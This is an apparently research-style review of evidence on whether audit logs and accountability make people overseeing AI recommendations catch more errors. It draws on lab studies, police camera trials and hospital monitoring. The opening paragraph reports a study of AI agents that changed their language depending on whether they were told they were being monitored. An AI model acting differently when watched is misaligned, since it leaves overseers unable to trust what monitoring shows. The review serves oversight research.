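*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) varied monitoring and recording, but its subjects were AI agents. Its 100 sessions covered five conditions. In one, the researchers told the agents that people at a university were monitoring, recording and evaluating them. In another, they told the agents that their audience would be people at a university but nobody was monitoring or recording the session. In a third, they said the only observer was an automated auditing system. The paper is about the register of the agents' language, so it doesn't show whether these conditions would change which recommendations an AI overseer approves or rejects. But a study of overseers could use similar conditions to separate having an audience from being recorded, and a human observer from an automated one.

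At least one study has had people keep records of their own AI use. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a writing programme in which Alshehri and colleagues had students log their prompts, the outputs they consulted, and each decision to accept or reject a suggestion, with the reason for it. The students' writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the programme also taught them a whole method for working with AI, and Tao and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the effect of the written justifications from that of the teaching.

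### Approval and override rates

Logs already produce many figures on how often people go along with an AI. The software behind a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs code, can count how often developers approve the agent's proposed actions. The December search had no query for such figures, so it doesn't show how many companies have published them. In a small example, Daryanto and colleagues calculated the students' 83.1% rate of taking up AI suggestions from stored interactions and screen recordings.

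Override rates describe what overseers do, but they are a poor guide to how well overseers decide. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. A log would normally show only that figure. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could tell that participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

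The AI was right in 75% of trials. Per 100 trials, participants rejected 20.8 of the 75 right recommendations (28%) and 9.7 of the 25 wrong ones (39%), so they could barely tell the two apart. They accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 63.9% of trials (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), compared with 75% if they had accepted everything. Another group could override the AI just as often but reach 94.5%, by rejecting all 25 wrong recommendations and only 5.5 of the right ones. A log without the correct answers could not be used to tell these two groups apart.

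The same experiment varied how the AI's advice appeared on the screen. This affected how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Since the AI was usually right, the groups that overrode it less often made more correct decisions.

An override rate is even less informative about the effect of logging, because every decision it counts was logged. A 5% override rate might have been 2% or 12% without the log. Comparing decisions before and after an AI system arrived won't usually help either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that observational studies in courts typically make this comparison. If a court gets the AI tool and its log on the same day, the comparison mixes the effects of the advice and the record. The review also describes researchers who use the random assignment of cases to judges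 to study when judges override an algorithm. This is a good way to study overrides, but it can show what the log does only if some judges work with the log and others work without it.

### Why there are so few tests

Audit trails have been tested so little on AI systems partly because field experiments on AI advice are rare. *Man and machine* counts one randomised field trial so far of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. A trial of the log that comes with the advice is even more specialised.

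The way organisations install logs makes such a trial harder. Ojewale and colleagues design the audit trail as a shared layer under all of an organisation's AI systems, so logging starts for everybody at once. We can fairly safely infer that most organisations have no unlogged group to compare. Even an organisation willing to create one would need a way to measure that group's decisions without the logs.

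External auditors also usually have little access to a company's internal logs, which companies may be unwilling or unable to share, as Ojewale and colleagues observe. A deployer could run the comparison itself, but it would be checking its own safeguard and could choose not to publish the result.

Another obstacle to testing is that it can be hard to know which decisions were right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice, deliberately gave participants no feedback, on the grounds that professionals often get none or get it only after a long delay. If an office doesn't learn for a year whether a claim was fraudulent, a three-month trial of its log can show how often caseworkers overrode the AI but not whether they were right to.

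Two further reasons are inferences about incentives, with no study to support them. First, the law requires logs but not proof that they have an effect. A provider can meet Article 12 of the EU's AI Act whether or not logging makes anyone more careful, so a compliance officer with a limited budget has little reason to pay for a trial. Second, companies that sell logging software have little to gain from a finding of no effect. Customers who need logs for compliance will buy the software anyway, and such a finding would remove a selling point. This reason is weaker than the others because a vendor confident in its product might still want a trial for the publicity.

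Researchers' habits probably contribute too, since trials of decision aids usually test the tool itself. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithms in college advising, argues that trials should also collect data on how people interpret recommendations and act on them, because otherwise nobody can explain why a tool worked or whether it would work elsewhere. Suitable trial designs already exist. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies randomised trials of such tools, including those that keep each person in one condition, move people between conditions, or switch sites over one after another. Researchers could use any of these designs to vary an audit log instead of an algorithm.

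The practical obstacles do not explain why laboratory tests are so scarce, because in a laboratory the researcher controls the log, owns the data and knows the correct answers. *Barriers to AI Adoption* shows that an experimenter can randomise visibility and measure the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives some reason to expect an effect, since it lists accountability among the factors with which automation bias appears to vary. The most likely explanation is that few people have thought to study the record separately from the advice.

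Laboratory experiments on crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, could overstate how much audit trails change what professional overseers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies may come from participants having no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. If so, telling crowdworkers that someone will read their decisions could have a large effect, because they were making little effort before. It might have much less effect on a caseworker who already cares whether a family gets its rent money.

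## Laboratory experiments on people held accountable for using automated advice

Psychologists were testing accountability as a remedy for automation bias in the 1990s, decades before the AI Act required logs. They told some people that they would have to answer for their decisions, and compared their errors with those of people who weren't told this. These experiments didn't involve audit trails, but they bear on the later steps of the six-step chain, where the question is whether overseers who expect a reader and a consequence catch more of the machine's mistakes.

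### How many errors an automated aid can add

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, the student had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

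The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

Even so, students with the aid got more of the 100 events right than students without it (88.7 against 83.7), so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, which suggests that people can stop looking at the gauges even when they know a machine is fallible.

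These numbers come from a simulation much simpler than today's software, but the problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

### Students and pilots

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias.

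In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability and automation. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people supervise an automated system and held some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those people made fewer omission and commission errors. This is the best evidence that the fifth and sixth steps of the chain can hold, at least when the correct information is on the screen and people only have to look at it. But according to Wilkins, the researcher in such experiments was present throughout and acted as an authority figure, which puts much more pressure on people than a log file does.

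The same group of researchers got a different result from professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in a computerised cockpit with opportunities for both kinds of error. Holding some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to performance. The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

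That second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign the instruction but not the feeling of accountability. A conscientious pilot may both feel more accountable and check more, without either causing the other. Checking more could also make pilots more likely to report feeling accountable afterwards. The researchers also made the comparison post hoc, and with enough comparisons, a few will show differences by chance.

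Accountability may still influence pilots, even though the instruction had no effect. They may have felt accountable in every condition, because their ordinary work already involves examiners and safety rules. If so, they resemble the conscientious caseworkers in the small model, who check with or without a log.

When the pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Overseers who are asked to explain their decisions could make the same mistake. For example, a caseworker explaining a decision a week later could sincerely describe a payslip that was never in the file. Written reasons, such as those in clinical records, may contain the same mistake if people write them after the event.

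### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review helps to make sense of the mixed results. Accountability does most good when people learn about it before they decide, don't know what the audience thinks, expect the audience to judge how they decided, and regard the audience as legitimate. Few real arrangements meet all of this. "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017). A typical audit trail meets the conditions only in part:

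| Condition | What a typical audit trail provides |
|---|---|
| People know before they decide that they may have to explain themselves | Yes, if the office tells them about the log and they remember it |
| They don't know which answer the audience would prefer | Often not, because caseworkers know their managers and can guess what they want |
| The audience will judge how they decided | Partly. The log contains times and perhaps a reason, but an appeal begins with a decision that someone thinks was wrong |
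| They regard the audience as legitimate | Unclear, because a log has no particular reader until someone opens it |

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have no past position to defend, will move towards those views because doing so takes little effort. It predicts that people who don't know the audience's views will criticise their own reasoning in advance, because they have to be ready for any objection. If a benefits office manager complains every month about fraud, a caseworker hardly needs to study a payslip to know which decision the manager would prefer. An outside reviewer with no known preference would give the caseworker more reason to study it.

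The 1989 model's third prediction is that people who must answer for a position they have already taken will put their effort into defending it. An audit trail can create such positions. Suppose a caseworker has accepted 30 flags of the same type, all on file, and notices that the thirty-first rests on a duplicate payslip. Rejecting it would raise the question of whether the other 30 should have been accepted. The first condition nominally holds, because the caseworker knew about the log before making any of these decisions. But when similar cases keep arriving, the caseworker has already taken a position before deciding most of them.

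Professionals may also respond differently from students. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to give more weight to the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever was socially acceptable to the people they answered to.

When accountability changes decisions, it may change only how much evidence people require before they answer yes. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers apply this to intelligence analysts who must judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. Unless pressure from above changes what information the analysts use or how they process it, they will make a different mix of errors without getting better at telling which countries are developing weapons.

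### Judging the process or the outcome

Most organisations mix two kinds of accountability. Under *process accountability*, a reviewer judges how someone decided, and under *outcome accountability*, how the decision turned out. A caseworker who examined every document and still paid a fraudulent claim would pass a process review but fail an outcome review.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments whose results mostly favour judging people on their process rather than the outcome. In separate studies, people under process accountability were less inclined to invest more in a failing project, gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched more thoroughly for information. One explanation is that process accountability is less stressful, since people are freer to think when they know a defensible method will protect them than when they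 know only that they must be right and have no guidance on how.

The effect of outcome accountability depends on the task. Patil and colleagues cite experiments by Langhe and colleagues in which it lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that required judging a pattern as a whole. Checking whether two payslips are identical is a simple analytical task, while judging whether an odd set of documents indicates fraud may be closer to judging a whole pattern.

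Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability didn't know what their evaluators counted as a good procedure, so they had to think of a procedure that would satisfy anyone. Real offices have manuals, and a caseworker who knows that reviewers look for an opened file and a completed reason field can supply both without thinking about the claim. Tetlock and Mellers likewise warn that process accountability can become a ritual that uses up attention on looking rigorous.

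The comparison between process and outcome accountability wasn't entirely fair. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that someone valued their views, while those under outcome accountability often got only a cash bonus for good results. Some of the benefit of process accountability could therefore come from respectful treatment.

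Small changes in wording might matter for the same reason. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain". They also contrast asking people to help the reviewer understand with demanding that they defend themselves. Nobody has fully worked out the effects of these differences, but an office that writes a notice about its log has to choose one tone or the other.

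Holding people accountable for both process and outcome may work better than process accountability alone. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, an experiment on forecasting, forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process. They also shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcomes. An ordinary audit trail allows only a limited review of the process. To review outcomes as well, the office would have to add to the trail what later investigation showed about each claim.

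### Later tests with automated advice

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017), is the other experiment Wilkins found. Fifty-two undergraduates tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat search, with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

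The result fits the idea that accountable people rely less on bad advice. But if the four groups were of equal size, each had only 13 students, and a real difference can easily go undetected in groups that small. Also, few offices would keep an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, and staying alert for one error in 20 cases, or one in 200, is a different task.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group got only general information about the system, one was also told that the system could make errors, and one was told that the decision was their own responsibility. The experiment also varied how heavily the dashboard summarised the data. Participants told about errors checked the AI's recommendations more intensively, but those told about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

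Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is a duty, from accountability, which means being prepared to explain oneself to someone. A message such as "the final decision is yours", or a line on a login screen, mentions no reader, interview or consequence, so it doesn't affect most of the chain. The warning about errors may have worked because it raised people's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which in the small model makes a check more worthwhile. Such a warning isn't a complete remedy, though, since Skitka's students had one too.

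Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is again a correlation, and more motivated participants may have done both.

Wilkins's own experiment removed the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half to expect an interview afterwards and told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the separate scores of player and partner, but not in the combined score, perceived workload or how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

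This suggests that an announcement can change behaviour even with nobody else in the room, though the evidence is weak. Wilkins tested 11 outcomes. If there were no real effects and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 43%. The three outcomes that did differ are closely connected, because sharing resources affects both scores, so they provide little independent confirmation of one another. The combined score did not change, so there is also little reason to think that person and machine did better together.

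#### Paying people to be right

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used money instead of an interview to hold participants accountable. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions on which their AI was almost always wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

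The figures below are for participants who had AI advice, first without money at stake and then with it.

| Experiment | How the advice and stakes appeared | Times they asked for advice, of 6 | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Advice on request, stakes explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Study 3 | Advice on request, reminder of stakes before each question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
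| Study 4 | Advice always shown, reminder before each question | Did not apply | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less and answer more accurately, and all these changes were statistically significant except the rise in accuracy from 1% to 2%. So even a small consequence can reduce reliance on an AI. But when money was at stake, participants with AI advice still did much worse than those without it, who got 33% right in Study 2 and 27% in Study 3. The participants with advice were also far more confident. In Study 2, with money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 with advice and 37.7 without it.

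The AI was nearly always wrong, so participants could improve just by distrusting it. The experiments therefore can't show whether money made them better at telling good advice from bad.

The consequence was also certain, because the researchers marked every answer and paid participants accordingly, whereas the benefits office in the earlier example reviews 1% of its entries. Participants with AI advice still got at least 83% of the questions wrong or left them unanswered, which is a reason not to expect much from a log that people think nobody reads.

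#### Selective use of advice

People can also follow advice selectively. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, planned to test whether accountability reduces this. In their earlier experiment, Dutch participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

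The planned follow-up repeats the experiment, but a randomly chosen group learns, before making any decisions, that it will be held accountable. A search by the authors' names and the topic found no published result. The question matters for audit trails because a caseworker could accept doubtful flags against one ethnic group, reject them for everyone else, and still have an ordinary override rate.

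### An interview is more than a log

Patil and colleagues cite 15 studies in which participants under process accountability expected an interview about how they had made their decisions. An interview is certain to happen, comes within the hour and concerns decisions the person still remembers. A log entry might lead to a conversation months later, or more likely to none. If an experiment with an interview finds fewer errors, this supports combining a log with a review staff expect, but it is little evidence about a log on its own.

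Most of these experiments recorded the control groups too, including the one that let a personnel specialist see how much workers relied on an AI. Wilkins told half of the participants that nobody was collecting data, but must have collected it anyway, because the thesis compares their scores. An office that logs everyone's work but reviews none of it may therefore be more like the control groups in these experiments than the accountable groups.

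Unlike overseers at work, participants in most of the experiments had too little time to learn that nobody would follow up, and Wilkins notes that it is unknown how long the effects last. Overseers at work may also fear blame for departing from an algorithm's advice, which could lead them to accept the advice instead of examining it.

One registered trial comes closer to testing a log. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan two online experiments of about 400 people each, in which participants forecast demand for products. In the first, some participants forecast without AI. The others differ in what they hear about the AI's reliability and in who is responsible for its errors, the participant or an outside team of analysts. The main outcome is "weight on advice":

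weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

Someone who first forecasts 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. As with override rates, a lower weight isn't necessarily better, so Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure how far the final forecasts are from true demand.

The second, more relevant experiment splits accountability into liability (who takes the blame), auditability (whether someone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI) to find out which affects reliance. With about 80 people in each of five groups, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.44 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest effect of monitoring.

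The registry lists October 2025 as the trial's start date and 10 January 2026 as the start of the intervention. Dharanikota and Ilango describe their plan as fixed before data collection, but they registered it on 30 March 2026, so anyone who uses the results should check which data, if any, were collected before then. In May 2026 the registry still listed the trial as ongoing and showed no results. The planned end date is December 2027.

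## Field trials that recorded people at work, with and without review

Laboratory experiments usually end before people can get used to being recorded. Field trials in ordinary workplaces last for months or years, and researchers have run them with workers including police officers, intensive care staff, truck drivers and village officials. None of these people was judging an AI's recommendation, but the trials are still useful because some only recorded people, while others added a public score, a talk with a supervisor or a warning.

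### Police officers with cameras

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) tested the effect of recording itself on police in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to work without one, and tracked both groups for at least seven months. Police rules required officers with cameras to start recording as soon as a call came in. Those officers uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the control group, so most officers followed their assignment.

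Yokum and colleagues compared police officers with and without cameras, which is a cleaner comparison than most accountability experiments allow, because researchers usually record everyone. The cameras made no detectable difference. They led to an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87 and a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints from the public rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, which was also compatible with no change. The study found no significant effects on arrests, court outcomes or other police activity, and the effects on its main measures were small in all seven police districts.

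The article doesn't report how much of the footage supervisors watched, but they can't have watched most of it. Each officer recorded 665 videos a year, averaging a little over 11 minutes each, or about 122 hours in total. For 1,189 officers, that is roughly 145,000 hours, which would take about 80 people working full-time to watch. An officer could reasonably expect that nobody would look at an ordinary recording unless someone complained. In terms of the six-step chain, the police captured the events and the officers knew it, but the chance that anyone would watch the recording of a given encounter was probably low.

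Yokum and colleagues consider several other explanations for their result:

- Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras.
- Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had whatever effect a camera can have. But the body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are around.
- Officers without cameras may have changed their behaviour too, because they worked alongside colleagues who had them. A mix of both groups answered about a third of all calls. But neither group's record changed when the cameras arrived, which counts against this explanation.

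Officers also report their own use of force. A camera could make them use less force and report it more honestly, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the official count. Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that cameras greatly changed unreported force but barely changed reported force.

#### Why an earlier trial looked so different

A smaller trial in Rialto, California, gave a more encouraging result. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) compared patrol shifts with and without cameras over one year, in a department with 115 sworn officers. According to the blog Crime in America, there were 17 uses of force in the shifts without cameras and 8 in the shifts with them. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime programmes, lists this difference as statistically significant but reports no significant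 difference in complaints.

The result rests on only 25 incidents, so a few chance events could have changed it. If there were equally many shifts of each kind and every incident was equally likely to fall in either, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur about 11% of the time. This is a cruder test than the one in the paper. The journal published a correction in September 2019, which anyone reusing the figures should check.

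The Rialto trial assigned cameras by shift, so the same officers worked both with and without a camera and could carry habits from one shift into the next. That would make the two kinds of shift more alike and hide part of any real effect, so it can't explain why Rialto showed the larger effect. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) named a later multi-site trial *Contagious Accountability*, after the idea that good behaviour can spread this way. The same problem would arise in a benefits office where logged and unlogged caseworkers share a room.

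Officers' discretion over when to record might explain some of the variation between cities. An officer who can leave the camera off during a difficult encounter has much less reason to behave differently. Yokum and colleagues cite a subgroup analysis of ten trials that attributed increases in force to this discretion. Limiting discretion may help, but it wasn't enough in the Washington trial, where the rules were strict and officers mostly followed them. On 98% of days in 2016, the department received at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended.

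Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined the results of 30 studies available by September 2019:

| Outcome | Average change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force by officers | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
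| Assaults on or resistance to officers | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and Lum and colleagues point out that it could reflect a change in who complains rather than better policing. People may be less inclined to make a false or doubtful complaint when they know a video exists. Similarly, a benefits office that installed a log and saw fewer appeals could be wrong to conclude that its caseworkers had become more careful.

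The effects also vary widely around the averages. CrimeSolutions rates one Australian camera programme as having harmful effects on both use of force and complaints. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little say over recording, but they call for further tests. They also note that contact between the treatment and control groups probably affected many of the studies. Their suggestions for police forces that already own cameras include using the footage for coaching and training, which the trials had mostly not examined.

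An AI audit trail usually gives overseers less discretion than a camera does, because the software writes the entry automatically. But a caseworker can still discuss a claim by phone before opening it, or type an uninformative reason. The trail would then contain every entry but omit much of how the caseworker decided.

### Intensive care staff and clean hands

If recording alone does little, it matters whether adding feedback to an existing recording does more. *Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (2012), by Armellino, Hussain and colleagues, describes a 17-bed intensive care unit where cameras covered every sink and hand sanitiser dispenser. Doorway sensors registered people entering and leaving. Remote auditors watched the video and passed or failed each entry or exit, depending on whether the person had cleaned their hands.

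For the first 16 weeks, the hospital recorded and scored its staff without giving them the results. Staff passed 3,933 of 60,542 times, or 6.5%. The hospital then displayed the unit's scores continuously on boards in the hallway and emailed summaries to supervisors. Staff passed 81.6% of the time in the next 16 weeks and 87.9% of the time in the 75 weeks after that.

Because the cameras and auditors were there throughout, the trial roughly compares keeping a record with using it, but accounts differ on whether staff knew what the cameras were for. In Relias Media's *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance*, an interview with two of the hospital's researchers, the hospital epidemiologist Bruce Farber says that staff knew about the cameras but did not clearly know their purpose. An ethicist quoted in the same article praises the hospital for telling staff that the cameras would monitor hand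 hygiene. If Farber is right, the first 16 weeks tested a recording that staff did not clearly understand, and the second step of the chain may have failed as well as the third.

Some of the improvement may also have come from staff learning the rule, rather than from expecting to be held accountable for breaking it. To pass the audit, they had to clean their hands both before and after each visit to a room, and within ten seconds. Many had believed that cleaning once, or wearing gloves, was enough. The hospital reinforced its training when the feedback began.

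The cameras recorded pass rates below 10% while observers on the ward were reporting 60%. Farber says that the video auditors used a much tougher definition, which must explain some of the gap. People may also clean their hands more often when they can see a colleague observing them. An inspector who sits beside a caseworker for a morning could likewise overestimate how carefully the office examines flags.

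The study had no comparison unit, so anything else that changed in the hospital at the same time could have contributed to the rise in compliance. Infection Control Today's *Study Finds Remote Video Auditing Dramatically Increases Hospital Hand Hygiene Compliance* reports that the hospital ran the programme with Arrowsight, which developed the system. Arrowsight's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

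Even so, the result is hard to dismiss entirely, because the rate rose from 6.5% to 81.6% and the improvement lasted well over a year. Farber told Relias Media that he could identify people from the video and had sometimes looked, but that the hospital had deliberately not pursued anyone. Managers did watch the group's score closely. Donna Armellino, who led the study, received updates twice a day and grew concerned when the rate fell to 85%. Staff therefore mainly faced a shared score that colleagues and managers could see, which fits the accountability theory described earlier, in which people want approval even when they face no penalty.

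Another hospital experiment suggests that the timing of feedback matters. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems*, a review, describes how Storey and colleagues gave staff on three wards badges that detected alcohol gel. In one phase, the system recorded staff without giving them feedback. In another, the badge changed from green to amber to red when someone failed to clean their hands. Compliance tripled to 66.5% with the coloured badges and stayed up when the researchers switched the colours off. In a later phase, staff got their results afterwards in tables and graphs, and compliance fell.

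The badge works mostly by reminding nurses of a missed step while they can still take it, which requires no supervisor. A benefits office could copy this with software that asks caseworkers to confirm when they are about to accept a flag without opening the payslips. If decisions improved, the prompt would be the cause, and the office might get the same benefit without keeping the data.

### Drivers with warning lights or a supervisor

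Reminders worked less well for truck drivers. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, fitted 315 vehicles at two American companies with cameras that faced both the road and the driver. A sudden movement, such as hard braking, made the system save 30 seconds of video. The researchers collected data for about two years and compared two ways of using the system:

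- *Warning lights.* A light in the cab flashed yellow or red when the driver made a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors received no summary of these warnings.
- *Coaching as well as lights.* Supervisors picked out videos of risky driving, watched them with the driver in private and talked about how to drive more safely.

One set of sites got the lights first and coaching later, a second set got coaching first, and a control set got neither. All the vehicles had cameras throughout. Bell and colleagues randomly sampled one video per vehicle per day, and the system's supplier rated how dangerous the driving was. The table shows the share of sampled videos with seriously risky driving.

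| | Before feedback | Lights only, before any coaching | Coaching and lights | After feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with feedback | 10.5% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Control sites | 12.6% | 9.8% across both middle periods | 9.8% across both middle periods | 10.6% |

Risky driving fell with lights alone, but it also fell at the control sites, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With coaching, the odds of risky driving fell to about half of what the change at the control sites would predict (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). Coaching with lights also did significantly better than lights alone. So drivers the system was already recording improved more when a supervisor used the recordings, and this comparison is close to the one that matters for an audit log.

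The size of the effect is less certain than that confidence interval suggests. Adding up the videos in each group gives an odds ratio of about 0.72, a noticeably weaker effect than the 0.52 from the statistical model, which allows for repeated measurements of the same vehicles and weighs the groups differently. Both figures suggest that coaching reduces mistakes, but someone planning a trial of audit trails shouldn't assume that it halves them.

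The design has other weaknesses. One company assigned its 13 sites at random, but the other didn't randomize its 7. Misplaced or blocked cameras spoiled 16% of the videos. The supplier rated the rest, but not collisions, because of concerns about liability. Some drivers shared vehicles, so the study can describe groups but not individuals. Every site, including the control sites, displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' collective safety. Bell and colleagues had no unrecorded drivers to compare, so they can't show whether the cameras and the graph caused the improvement at the control sites.

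It is also unclear why the coaching worked. A session could teach drivers something, show them how their driving looks to others, or make them worry about their jobs. Bell and colleagues did not know what was said in the sessions or what the companies did to drivers who kept taking risks. The low rate of risky driving after the coaching stopped suggests that drivers had learned better habits, though they may also have suspected that someone could still watch the videos.

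Seat belts are a useful contrast because wearing one takes no skill, and both companies already required it, so these drivers knew what they were supposed to do. At the coached sites, the share of videos showing someone unbelted fell from 21.3% before any feedback to 14.2% with coaching, while at the control sites it rose from 31.2% to 40.1%. After the coaching ended, the change from baseline at the coached sites was no longer significantly better than at the control sites.

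The lights may have done little because they reacted to harsh manoeuvres, while many common problems, such as using a phone or not wearing a seat belt, involve no sudden movement. By contrast, a badge that turns red when a nurse forgets to clean their hands responds to the mistake itself. Automatic feedback on an overseer's work would face the same difficulty as the lights. Software can detect that a caseworker decided in four seconds, but it can't show them which flag was wrong unless someone already knows.

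### Hospital staff who opened the wrong records

The closest thing to a trial of an ordinary software log comes from a large American medical centre. Its system recorded who opened which patient's file and flagged staff who had no apparent reason to do so. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees flagged between January and July 2018. A randomly selected 219 got an email the same night, and the other 225 got none. The email told recipients that the system had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy.

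Of the people who got the email, 4 (2%) opened a record without permission again by the end of July. Of the people who didn't get it, 90 (40%) opened records without permission again, 326 times in all. The medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so penalties did not cause the difference. The email made it obvious that someone was reading the log and suggested that people could get into trouble.

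The same system logged both groups, so this is strong evidence that a log can fail to deter people until someone shows that they are reading it. But the trial included only people who had already broken the rule despite the log, so it can't show how many of their colleagues stayed out of patients' files because they knew about the log. A log that a few hundred people ignore might still deter nearly everyone else.

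The email also explained the rule, and some employees may not have known that looking up a relative or friend without written permission was forbidden. In the control group, 313 of the 326 repeat incidents involved the same patient as the first, which would fit employees checking repeatedly on someone they cared about. An email that explained the rule without mentioning that anyone had noticed the access might have prevented some of these repeats, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one.

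The report's title calls the study a "nonrandomized" trial, but its methods section describes random selection. That section also contains an unrelated sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. One of the three researchers works at Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a difference as large as 2% against 40%, but they are a reason to be careful with the exact figures.

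Offices could copy this design quite easily. A supervisor could send a short message to a random half of the caseworkers who accept a flag without opening the file, then compare how often each half does it again. That would test whether caseworkers open more files when they know someone is reading the audit trail. The office would need to plant known errors to measure whether they then recognise the false flags.

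### Village roads and value-added tax

Olken's 2007 trial in Indonesia changed the chance of an audit directly. Villages were building roads with public money, and government auditors normally checked only a small share of the projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned in advance that an audit was certain. Independent engineers later estimated what each road had cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the spending the villages reported.

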